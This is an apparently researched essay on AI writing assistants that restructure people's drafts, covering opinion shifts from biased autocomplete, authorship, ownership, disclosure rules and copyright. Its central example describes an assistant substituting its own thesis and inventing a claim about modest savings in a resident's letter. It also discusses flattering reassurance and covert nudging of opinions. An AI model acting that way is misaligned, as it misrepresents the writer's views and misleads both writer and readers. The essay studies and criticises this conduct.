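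Ordinary persuasion could also play a part. The suggestions contained real arguments, and most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, even when it disagreed with them. But persuasion seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the list of arguments had a much weaker effect. Jakesch and colleagues add that the posts favored the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas a writer who was gradually being convinced should favor it more as the post goes on.

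About 30% of the people given autocomplete in the first of the 2026 experiments accepted none of the AI's words, and both Dolan and Scientific American report that their attitudes shifted too. If so, people's opinions can move without their adopting the AI's sentences, which favours attention as the explanation over the theories about believing what one has written. Williams-Ceci says, a little more cautiously, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean only that the average shift remained when the researchers counted those people.

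The failed warnings are some evidence against dissonance as the cause of the shift. Researchers still disagree about when dissonance occurs, according to *Vicarious Dissonance*, but some think it requires a sense of personal responsibility. Someone who knows the tool is biased has an excuse for what they wrote, so on that view a warning should have reduced the shift. The failure is less surprising if the cause is attention, because knowing that an argument is one-sided doesn't bring the other side's reasons to mind.

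Writing can apparently change opinions without any AI. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), some participants wrote from the perspective of people they disagreed with. Immediately afterwards, 68% of them had shifted their stance in the direction the researchers counted as an improvement. They knew the view wasn't theirs, so they are unlikely to have inferred their opinion from the text. Having to think of the other side's reasons seems a better explanation. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically clear.

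This evidence slightly favours attention as the explanation, but several causes may operate at once. Researchers could test the role of attention by having writers list the other side's reasons before they answer the survey. If attention is the main cause, much of the shift should disappear.

### How long a shift might last

Nobody knows how long the effect of writing with autocomplete lasts, because these experiments measured opinions soon after the task. Studies of conversations with AI give a rough idea. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an initial shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. Among the people who wrote from the other side's perspective, the share who had moved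 also fell, from 68% to 46% by the follow-up.

A shift from co-writing would probably fade in a similar way, but it might last longer if the writer has to defend the published opinion later, or uses the same assistant every day and gets the same push again. Even a short-lived change could matter in the resident's case, because the council plans to close the branch in April.

### From autocomplete to a finished draft

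One difference between the resident's situation and these experiments is that nobody has told the assistant to argue for a particular side. Jakesch and colleagues chose an extreme bias to find out what was possible, and even that moved beliefs by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Tsirtsis and colleagues found unintended bias when models edited people's posts, but it was usually slight, so its effect on the writer's beliefs is probably slight too.

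The resident has also done the thinking before the AI restructures anything, since the mother, the crossword and "its not a shop" are all in the note. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. This is sensible but may not be enough. The people who wrote about fracking had opinions weeks before the experiment, and their opinions still shifted. Having one's reasons on paper as well may help, but the experiments didn't test that.

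When an AI restructures a resident's letter, it returns a complete first-person statement of what the resident thinks. The closest research on how such a statement affects the writer's beliefs does not involve AI. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, gave people a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, secretly altered their answers to put them in the opposite camp, and asked them to explain the altered answers. People detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some then changed how they intended to vote. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that similar false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the other party's candidate, "at least momentarily". The researchers think that people treated the answers as evidence of their own views, as self-perception theory predicts.

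Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same trick in Argentina but found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. The resident might similarly accept the value-for-money letter while feeling that something about it is slightly off. These studies may exaggerate how readily writers would adopt a changed argument, because a mark on a survey is probably easier to forget than a reason one has just typed.

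No experiment appears to measure people's beliefs before and after an AI restructures a draft they have finished. Röttger and colleagues came close, but the main paper reports only how strongly writers agreed with a proposition beforehand, not after they approved the AI's version. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes one study that measured opinions before and after a discussion with an AI, and another that examined the changes people made to their own emails with AI feedback and the quality of those revisions.

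*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, from 2023, is the closest in design. The researchers had GPT-3 suggest rewordings of messages that people had already typed in a chat about gun policy, and asked about their views on gun regulation before and after. But a reworded message can also change how the other person replies, so the design can't separate the effect of the rewording from the effect of the conversation. Rewording single messages also changes much less than restructuring an argument.

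Even a good before-and-after measure could miss the value-for-money letter's effect on the resident. These experiments mostly measure how strongly people support or oppose something, and the letter might change only the resident's reasons. Researchers would have to ask about those reasons too, and ask again some weeks after the letter was sent.

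## Whether the finished text is still the writer's own

Once the resident signs the letter, the council will treat it as the resident's, whoever arranged it. What makes a text somebody's own is less obvious. Medical journals have had to set rules for authorship, partly because ghostwriting was common in medicine. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) summarises these rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expects an author to have helped conceive the work or analyse its data, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for all of it.

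Those conditions suggest four tests for the library letter: who came up with the ideas, who chose the words and their order, who endorses the result, and who can defend it under questioning. The table applies these tests to the two rearrangements of the note and to the value-for-money letter.

| Test | Duty first | Figure first | Value for money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas | The resident's | The resident's facts, but the assistant's choice of main reason | The resident's facts, but the assistant's thesis |
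| Words and order | The resident's words in the assistant's order | The resident's words in the assistant's order | Both the assistant's |
| Endorsement | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Defence | Yes | Only if 212 visitors are enough to justify the cost | Not the claim about modest savings |

Endorsement tells us least here, because the resident would probably sign any of the three letters.

The version that leads with the figure keeps the resident's words but not their argument. An assistant could instead keep the argument and rewrite every sentence, which would preserve more of the resident's thinking even though fewer of their words remained. Speechwriters do this for politicians, and few people conclude that the policies belong to the speechwriter.

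The most revealing test for a letter like this one is whether the resident can defend it. The resident can explain why a few people matter, but not why the savings are modest, because the assistant made that up. The test can be wrong in both directions, though. A barrister can defend somebody else's case, and a nervous resident might go blank at a council meeting when asked about a duty they have felt for years.

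### Dividing the credit

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz gave people scenarios in which human and AI partners contributed different kinds and amounts of work, with or without being asked. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), all three factors affect how much credit people give an AI. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, also concludes that people don't judge a creative contribution by its amount alone. An assistant that adds one sentence about a false economy may therefore deserve more of the credit, or the blame, than one that corrects forty apostrophes. The assistant also added that sentence unprompted, whereas the resident did ask for some kind of structure.

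Software that traces contributions usually identifies who wrote or changed each passage, so it would credit the resident with every sentence of the version that leads with the figure. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) proposes tracing a work's goals instead, including who introduced each requirement and who indirectly influenced it during the conversation. This approach could show that the decision to answer the budget with a number came from the assistant.

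Mathematicians have a similar problem when an AI supplies part of a proof. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on research in information theory, considers a theorem that depends on a lemma (an intermediate result) from an AI. If the authors check the lemma, readers have more reason to trust the theorem, but the lemma still came from the AI. The paper recommends describing who did what, because "human-proved" and "AI-proved" can both mislead. For the letter that leads with the duty, a fair description would be "the resident's reasons, in an order the assistant chose."

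### Feeling that a text is one's own

Psychologists use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured it in 176 people who each wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words. Participants wrote a partnership email without AI help, a project proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model presented as "Emma", a coach for style and tone. In both AI tasks, participants had to request each suggestion, which was at most one sentence long and stayed grey until they accepted it.

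After each task, participants rated their ownership of the text, responsibility for it, and personal and emotional connection to it. On a seven-point scale, average ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. The difference between the AI tasks is too small to show that presenting the AI as a coach helps. Participants found both AI tasks about 0.9 points less demanding than the email, and raters judged the three texts broadly similar in quality.

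Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so some of the fall in ownership could be due to the task. People may care less about a proposal for an invented project. Nobody wrote a cover letter without AI, so we can't tell how much Emma reduced their sense of ownership.

The result on personal style is more secure because the researchers chose at random whose style the AI would imitate. Half the participants supplied a sample of their writing, from which GPT-4o extracted five traits, such as tone and sentence structure, to imitate in its suggestions. These participants rated their ownership 0.43 points higher than the others did, yet they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI, on top of the typical 30% or so. A writer's sense of ownership is therefore a poor guide to who chose the words.

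In an earlier experiment, Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writing of half their 30 participants and gave the other half generic texts, but told everyone that the texts were personalised. Both groups felt about the same degree of ownership, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But in the larger study, only the personalised group handed over a writing sample, so part of the 0.43 might come from their believing that the AI had learned their style.

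These experiments used suggestions or ready-made texts, and neither asked an AI to restructure a finished draft. Other research gives mixed hints about how the resident would feel. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes studies in which people felt less ownership when the AI acted as writer than when it acted as editor, and less with suggested paragraphs than with suggested sentences. People who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) adds that AI help with generating ideas lowers ownership. The resident should feel more ownership because the note is a long prompt full of the resident's own ideas, but getting a whole letter back from the assistant probably won't help.

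Low ownership doesn't necessarily bother people, as the satisfied heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study showed.

### Signing it anyway

People also put their names to text that they don't feel they own. In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, edited up to 30 words of one that GPT-3 had written, chose one from three GPT-3 postcards, and accepted another GPT-3 postcard unchanged. They then rated who each text should belong to, from −50 (me) to +50 (AI).

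Participants generally thought that all three kinds of AI postcard should belong to the AI. Editing a text made them feel more in control than choosing or accepting one, but didn't clearly increase their sense of ownership. Yet most gave only their own names in the website's author field, and only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any of these postcards.

A second experiment, with 96 people, suggests that many people in the first weren't trying to hide anything. This time participants chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them named the AI. Some people in the first experiment may not have thought of putting an AI in an author field. But everyone in the second experiment got a finished postcard that they couldn't edit, so the menu may not explain the whole difference.

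The second experiment also compared the AI with a human ghostwriter. Participants saw two postcards, one supposedly by an AI and the other by a person called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. Of the 96 participants, 79 credited Sasha, slightly more than credited the AI. Participants also felt slightly more ownership of the postcard they thought was by an AI. Some called the AI a tool, like Word. One said of crediting a human writer, "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" So the credit they gave depended partly on what they thought they owed the other writer.

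Researchers have more reason to be careful than someone writing a postcard from an imaginary trip, but few of them report using AI either. Awesome Capital's blog post *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use in manuscripts they had submitted to medical journals, though the share who used AI is probably higher.

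### What journals ask authors to declare

The main bodies that advise journals agree that an AI can't be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) explains in its 2023 position statement, *Authorship and AI tools*, that an AI can't take responsibility for the work, and also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. These reasons would apply even if an AI had written every word.

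ICMJE and COPE agree less about which kinds of help an author has to declare. ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should disclose which tool they used and why. *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors that correcting spelling and grammar is generally acceptable, while generating content "must be considered in the context of the work". COPE tells authors who use AI in writing a manuscript to disclose it in the methods section or a similar section.

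The STM Association, which represents academic publishers, comes closest to defining levels of editing. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) separates improving the clarity of language from drafting content, which includes using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". If the library letters were papers, the three sets of rules would seem to apply to changes like those in the letters as follows.

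| Body | Correcting grammar | Reordering the writer's points | Adding a thesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICMJE | Acceptable, but disclose it | Not mentioned, so disclose it | Depends on the work; disclose it |
| COPE | Disclose it | Disclose it | Disclose it |
| STM Association | No need to disclose it | Unclear, but drafting if the AI rewrites much of the text | Drafting, so the publisher decides |

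Of the three, only the STM Association treats some editing as too minor to mention. None of them classifies restructuring, although it can change an argument more than a lot of rewriting does. An author who asked an AI to reorder a discussion section could honestly call that language editing, because few words would be new.

A stricter rule might not catch this either. The Royal Society, in *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, requires authors in its journals to state which elements of a work AI generated. An author can identify a generated paragraph or figure much more easily than a change in the argument's order or the removal of an admission.

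In *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and other editors of bioethics and humanities journals (2023) distinguish uses that augment an author's existing work from uses meant to replace it. This distinction fits restructuring better. The letter that leads with the duty augments the resident's reasoning, while the value-for-money letter replaces it. But an editor would have to see the original notes to tell which had happened, and authors don't normally submit those.

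### What US copyright law protects

Copyright law protects expression and leaves ideas and facts free for anyone to use, so it leads to almost the opposite answer from judging authorship by ideas. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office applied this principle to work made with AI and concluded that AI output can have copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Using a machine as a tool doesn't remove protection from what a person created.

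Two older cases cited by the Office show when giving instructions makes someone an author. In one, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The court held that these were only ideas and didn't make the organisation a joint author. In the other, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps. The man was the author, because the printer didn't change the substance of his expression. An assistant is like the printer when it corrects the resident's apostrophes, but much more like the sculptor when it is told to "make this into a proper argument" and writes a new letter, except that an AI can't own the copyright either.

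The law firm Reed Smith explains that users who put their own text into an AI system keep the copyright in any of their expression that survives in the output. The resident would therefore keep the copyright in "she just sat by the radiator and did the crossword" in a restructured letter. Copyright would probably not protect the order, because no human chose it. If the resident then rearranged the letter creatively, copyright could protect that arrangement, based on the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

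Under copyright, the resident would own very little of the value-for-money letter, because almost none of their wording survives in it. The same would be true of a faithful rewrite that kept every reason but changed every sentence. The resident would own almost all of the version that leads with the figure, even though it makes a different argument. Copyright is therefore nearly useless for deciding whose argument a letter makes. It matters more for a memoir or a novel, where the wording is much of what the writer has to sell.

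The courts haven't changed this. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Reed Smith says this leaves in place the rule that a work made entirely by AI can't have copyright. *Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to ordinary use. Jason Allen made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, according to the law firm McBrayer. He sued after the Copyright Office refused three times to register it. In a January 2026 court filing, the government argued that the image Allen selected from Midjourney's outputs was "machine-made" and had no copyright. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A ruling for Allen might help people who steer an AI through many rounds of revision, but the resident typed only one instruction.

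### Whether endorsement is enough

Many people would say none of this matters if the resident reads the letter and agrees with it. One of Draxler and colleagues' participants thought AI text was fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text". There is a good case for this view. People sign petitions and greetings cards they didn't write, and nobody thinks that dishonest. Some people recognise their opinion much more easily than they state it. If only those who drafted their own arguments could claim them, good writers would have an unfair advantage.

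But people often approve text without examining it, like the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study who accepted suggestions they hadn't finished reading. Approval can also be reluctant, as Carver's was when he let Lish's version of his stories go ahead.

The writer may also be unable to tell later which ideas were their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. If a councillor asks in April whether the point about value for money was the resident's own, the resident could sincerely give the wrong answer.

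Endorsement settles who is responsible. A resident who signs a letter claiming that the savings are modest has to answer for that claim, even if they didn't notice it. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* warns against treating responsibility and contribution as the same thing. A record of who contributed what can't determine who should answer for a mistake. And the resident's willingness to answer for the letter doesn't show that its argument came from them, or even that they believe it.

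A better version of the endorsement view would require the resident to know what they are endorsing. They would have to see that the letter, unlike their note, rests on value for money, and decide that they prefer the new reason. The argument would then be theirs in the way that most people's arguments are, since few of us invent our own reasons. The idea would still have come from the assistant. That would matter in an exam or a research paper, where readers give credit for originality, but councillors mainly need to know what the resident thinks.

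A councillor could find out by asking something the letter doesn't cover, such as whether the branch should close if the savings turn out to be large. Going by the note, the resident would say no, because the council still owes those people a library. The councillor could fairly reply that this isn't what the resident wrote.

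## When the assistant's own structure serves the writer better

Sometimes the writer is better off if the assistant chooses the order of the argument, and sometimes even the thesis. Suppose a resident asks an assistant to turn a note into a letter to a councillor. The note begins "ok so the library on Marsh Lane" and reaches its best point halfway through. The councillor can't ask the resident about the letter until after reading it, and may be too busy to read that far. If the assistant only fixes the punctuation, it preserves the resident's argument, but the councillor may never reach it.

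### What a light edit leaves undone

The simplest reason to restructure a draft is that the writer wants it. For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers about AI. One described writing out "really messy" bullet points and having ChatGPT turn them into a letter to save time, a request that correcting the spelling alone would not meet.

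Other writers don't see the strongest point their material supports. Suppose a tenant's notes list six boiler failures over five months, four calls to the landlord and three visits from an engineer who reset the same valve each time. The tenant has written this up as a complaint about a rude receptionist. The notes support a much stronger complaint, that the landlord has known about a recurring fault for months and hasn't fixed it. An assistant that opens with this is adding a synthesis the tenant never wrote, but it follows from the tenant's own facts, and the tenant would probably be glad of it.

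*What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with six people from a student developer community. Each person prepared two short opinions, one with a single AI and one with three AI roles: an interviewer who asked questions, a mentor who organised and an opponent who objected. One useful summary turned a person's scattered thoughts into a structure they could draft from. A useful question made someone consider whether the community's real problem was its size or something more specific. The mentor was least useful when it reassured people and left the argument unchanged. The pilot is too small to show how often an assistant's structure helps, but it does show what the participants found helpful about it.

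Reassurance does the most harm when the argument fails as it stands. If the resident's only reason had been the new flats next door, no arrangement of the note would have made it convincing. An assistant that praised the letter's passion and tidied its sentences would be flattering the resident, who would then learn from the council that the argument was weak. A more honest assistant would say that the hint proves nothing and suggest building the letter on the two bus journeys instead. Writers of research papers can need the same honesty, since both PhD students in Liao and colleagues' study thought most of the retractions they identified were warranted.

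A rule of always keeping the writer's structure also favours people whose drafts are well organised. Someone with only one free evening, or writing in their third language, may have just as good a case but be unable to organise it. Shamoon and Burns made a similar complaint about tutors who would only ask questions.

### What writers hand over, and when

Writers object to some kinds of help more than others. Reza and colleagues divided writing into planning, putting ideas into words, reviewing the text and monitoring the whole process. They found that people guard whatever they see as their main contribution. Academic and other non-fiction writers wanted the ideas to be their own and were fairly relaxed about AI wording them, while novelists cared most about the sentences.

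One non-fiction writer let ChatGPT organise ideas but considered the "logical flow" their own. That division works if organising means grouping notes under headings, but a writer who delegates the order of an argument may also be delegating some of its logic.

The writers also gave AI more to do when they were short of time, the text was unimportant, they doubted their own skill, or they trusted the AI. One would let it do "almost all the work" on a minor email, but on an important project would treat it as an editor whose changes they could reject. The library letter is both urgent and important to the resident, so these considerations conflict.

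Oloff Biermann and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied seven hobbyist and 13 professional writers before ChatGPT existed. According to UBC Science's *Storytellers want AI writers to respect their personal values and writing strategies* (2022), none wanted to stop coming up with their own ideas. Several professionals would happily have let AI do the drafting, but the hobbyists wanted to keep that "labour of love". However, one hobbyist in Reza and colleagues' study, a fantasy writer, used AI for prompts and settings to get to the writing sooner.

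Other interview studies also found that writers differ. *Holding the Line* (Behrooz, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that most of its 37 writers wanted some AI help, though some were comfortable only with firm boundaries. In *From Pen to Prompt* (2024), 18 creative writers who regularly used AI decided which work to keep for themselves based on values such as authenticity and craftsmanship.

*Co-Writing with AI* surveyed 107 UK students and found that 55% used AI for ideas, 46% for planning, 44% for drafting and 43% for reviewing. Most used it at only one to three stages. Of those who used it for drafting, 49% gave it a rough paragraph, asked for better flow or a stronger argument, and chose which suggestions to keep, and 34% had it turn bullet points into paragraphs. Students who used AI were about as confident in their writing as those who didn't, but those who avoided it for planning,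 drafting or reviewing cared more about their identity as authors. Whether students avoid AI therefore seems to depend more on what they value than on how well they think they write.

### What people will pay for

In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used payments to measure how much people value AI help with writing, rather than relying on what people say they want in interviews and surveys. They offered 379 people either $3 to write a short essay or story alone, or a randomly chosen amount from $1.50 to $4.50 to write it with an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT would only edit the text for some participants, while for the others it would write a first draft that they could direct and revise.

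On average, people would give up $0.85 for the draft but only $0.10 for the editing. They valued the draft more for stories ($1.24) than for essays ($0.45). Among essay writers, the less confident half valued the draft at $0.68 and the more confident half at $0.17. Confident story writers would have needed an extra $0.36 to accept the editing.

People wanted the deeper help, but it had more drawbacks. Essay writers who started from ChatGPT's draft finished sooner than those who wrote alone, but they enjoyed the work less, took less pride in the result and felt less able to express themselves. They were also less willing to take responsibility if critics called the essay deceptive or biased. Editing help reduced effort and errors without any of these drawbacks.

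These comparisons are weaker evidence than the prices, because people chose how they would write, and those who took the draft may have cared less about the essay to begin with. ChatGPT also wrote its draft from the topic alone. Restructuring the library note would fall between the two kinds of help, since the resident has supplied the reasons but not the structure.

Starting from the writer's own material may not solve the problem of ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people whose AI drew on passages they had highlighted while reading relied on it more than the comparison group did, and rated their ownership of the text lower, at 3.7 against 4.8. But choosing passages from somebody else's text is a much smaller contribution than writing the library note.

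A newer experiment, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), compared help with thinking to help with wording. In it, 401 people wrote a letter of thanks or a reflection on what they were grateful for, while GPT-4o either asked them questions, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby, or suggested the next words. People found the suggested words easier to use than the questions, and their mood improved more with them. Those who got questions credited themselves with more of the text when dividing ownership between "me" and the AI, but a separate ownership scale showed no clear difference. Nobody wrote without AI, so the experiment can't show that either kind of help was better than none. But it suggests that supplying words can benefit a writer even in a very personal text, where one might expect questions to work better.

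Questions also take effort to answer. *Writers want AI collaborators to respect their personal values and writing strategies*, a University of British Columbia thesis, found that giving people more control over a co-writing system increased their satisfaction and sense of ownership but gave them extra work.

### Who gains from the help

People who seldom write may gain the most from larger contributions. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three argumentative essays: one alone, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence on request, and one with it suggesting the next paragraph. Two people rated the essays on a seven-point scale. Paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.18 points on average, while sentence suggestions lowered it by 0.29. The researchers think single sentences interrupted people's thinking, whereas a paragraph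 gave them a framework to adapt.

People who didn't write regularly gained 0.53 points from the paragraphs, and regular writers gained 0.07. Professionals showed no clear gain, but there were only about seven of them. The paragraphs also lowered people's sense of ownership by 5.65 points on a 20-point scale and their satisfaction by 1.89. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's assistants, and it continued people's essays rather than reorganising them. The result is still a reason not to assume that the smallest intervention is always the safest.

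The largest experiment tested a more modest kind of help, software that flagged errors and suggested clearer wording. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) followed 480,948 people who joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, got the software while writing their profiles. It improved the weakest writing most, and people who got it were 8% more likely to be hired than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%).

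Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the software and 8.835 for those who didn't, which suggests that it didn't help poor workers pass as good ones. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see what applicants could do. Only about 18% of the applicants they analysed came from English-speaking countries, so many of the others were probably writing in a second language. However, the experiment can't show how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants. It is also better evidence for polishing than for restructuring, because the software worked on words and sentences and didn't change the order of the points.

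There is less evidence for writers with disabilities. Reza and colleagues mention tools for people with dyslexia or a stutter, but give no results for them. A writer with dyslexia might have a clear argument in mind but find it exhausting to rearrange and reread paragraphs. A finished structure could help them much more than a list of queries. They would also find that structure harder to check, which makes an unannounced change of argument more serious.

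### What readers make of it

For opinion writing, the best evidence on readers comes from Röttger and colleagues, who had 10,017 people rate the British writers' paragraphs and the AI versions without knowing which was which. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. The AI also helped weaker writers more. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. Readers were also much more likely to take the writer for a native English speaker when they read the AI version.

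In two other experiments, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers with slightly more money in a game and moved 1.4 points further towards the writers' opinions on a 100-point scale. A resident trying to save a library might reasonably want that advantage.

But the AI versions also made the writers' opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme, which most writers said they wouldn't want. The AI versions were more persuasive only for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed readers' impressions. The measure of change combined 20 ratings, including clarity and informativeness, so a paragraph could score highly partly because the AI had made it much clearer. The result therefore doesn't show that persuasion requires misrepresenting the writer.

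Röttger and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by generating several versions and choosing the one that a trained model predicted would best match the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but it also lost some of the gains in clarity and confidence. Writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may manage the trade-off better.

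Across the 20 ratings, the average change was 4.8 points when the AI was told to rewrite the writer's full paragraph and 10.5 when it knew only how strongly the writer agreed. This suggests that by working from the note, an assistant can give the resident some of the benefit with less distortion.

None of these experiments shows that readers understand a restructured argument better. Röttger and colleagues asked readers to rate how clear a paragraph was, but people can find a text clear and still mistake its point. A better test would give some readers the library note and others the restructured letter, then ask them what the resident wants and why. If most readers of the letter identified the duty to a few people and most readers of the note missed it, that would be much stronger evidence for restructuring than any clarity rating. The value-for-money letter would fail this test even if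 readers rated it clear.

### What the writer may not learn

A writer who always gets a finished structure may never learn to make one, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Dhillon and colleagues write that quality dropped when people went from paragraph suggestions back to working alone, and they compare this to learned helplessness. Their figures don't support the claimed drop. The estimated effect of having just used paragraph suggestions was positive 0.06 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single session could hardly show a loss of skill anyway.

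*Co-Writing with AI* cites studies that suggest subtler drawbacks. In one, people performed better with AI but became less aware of how well they were doing. In another, people who were more confident in the AI put less effort into critical thinking. Students who used AI for ideas rated its effect on their learning at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.91 among those who didn't. Either group could be wrong, and students who think AI helps them learn are more likely to use it.

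AI can also teach. *NIRVANA* (2026), which presents a dataset on how students use AI for essays, cites work on a legal writing tool whose feedback improved both students' writing and their learning. That tool commented on the students' work, so its success doesn't show that students would learn as much from a reorganised essay. They might learn something from one, as Burns did from a supervisor's corrections, but only if they compare it with their own draft.

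Writers may also remember less of an argument that an assistant organized for them. People misremember which ideas came from an AI, but we can't infer from this whether the resident could still explain the letter's argument at a council meeting without the letter. Writing out the argument unaided might have been useful practice for that meeting, even if the letter was worse.

### What different texts have to lose

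How much these costs matter depends on what the text is for.

| Text | What a new structure could offer | What the writer could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine memo | The decision and deadline at the top | Very little, if the facts stay right |
| Grant summary | The question, method and benefit where reviewers expect them | Control over what the project promises |
| Political opinion | A main point with reasons that support it | Their own reason, or the strength of their view |
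| Personal account | Events that a stranger can follow | Their sense of what mattered, and their voice |
| Student essay | A clearer case for the marker | Practice in working out an argument |

A manager who gives the assistant rough notes about a room change wants people to go to the right room. If the assistant reorders everything and removes all of the manager's style, probably nobody will mind.

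The assistant can also put a grant summary in a standard order, but it needs to take more care with the claims. If it turns "we will test whether the method helps patients" into "this project will improve patient care", the summary may read better but commit the researchers to a result they can't guarantee.

A writer's reasons are much of what they have to offer in a political opinion. One of Hong and colleagues' participants would let AI do little more than fix typos in a public post, to keep "my thoughts at that moment". Another was more willing to send a message to a community leader because the AI had added practical details. The post was meant to express a view and the message was meant to get something done, so these preferences are compatible, but the library letter has to serve both purposes.

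A sensible structure can harm a personal account more than a clumsy one can. If the resident were writing about the mother for the family and started with the Tuesdays, an assistant might start with the father's death instead and proceed in order. But much of the piece's meaning may lie in the resident's choice of where to start. The resident might still welcome help getting started, as many of Bui and colleagues' participants did.

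For a student essay, the usual priorities can reverse. The student may not care about the argument, but they could lose practice in building one, and a better essay doesn't make up for that. An exception would be a student who has already shown that they can build an argument and now needs help with English.

The same person can want very different treatment for different texts. The writer who had ChatGPT turn messy bullet points into letters, also a professional novelist, told Reza and colleagues that they would happily delegate most of the writing of a research paper because the format is so rigid. They were "least willing" to give way to anyone, including an AI, on the sentences in a novel.

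## Ways to hand back a restructured argument

When a draft needs a new structure, the assistant can ask questions, comment on the draft or propose an outline instead of sending back a finished text right away. The more of the work the assistant does, the more time the writer saves, but the harder it is to notice a changed argument. The times in this table are rough guesses for a text as short as the library letter.

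| What the assistant returns | What the writer can see and refuse | The writer's time | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions only | Each question | The most, since the writer does all the writing | Too many questions |
| Comments in the margin | Each comment, beside the unchanged draft | Nearly as much | The writer ignores them, or pastes in the AI's wording |
| An outline for approval | The order and the main reason, before there is any prose | A minute or two | Vague headings that would fit several arguments |
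| Tracked changes | Every changed word | A few seconds per change | The writer accepts them all, or misses their combined effect |
| Two or three structures | The choice between them | A few minutes | Too much to compare |
| A full rewrite with a list of changes | The new text, and whatever the list mentions | The least | Approval without reading, or a list that omits the real change |

### Questions only

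Questions leave all the wording to the writer, but the writer has to notice them. In the gratitude experiment by Bui and colleagues, the AI asked a question when a participant hadn't typed for 20 seconds, and some participants overlooked these questions. The AI that suggested words did so after about one second, where the person was writing. People may have found the questions less usable partly because of when and where they appeared.

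An assistant can also ask too much. Hong and colleagues told the interviewer in their pilot to ask one focused question at a time, without leading the user. The interviewer's questions helped when they exposed a missing fact or an assumption, but not when the interviewer drifted into vague agreement. This suggests testing any clarifying question by asking whether different answers would lead to different letters. "What tone would you like?" mostly fails that test in the resident's case, because the note already has a tone.

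### Comments in the margin

The best evidence on comments comes from a randomised trial at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a system that commented on vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks in peer reviews, but left all the changes to the reviewers. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to be eligible for comments, and 18,946 received them.

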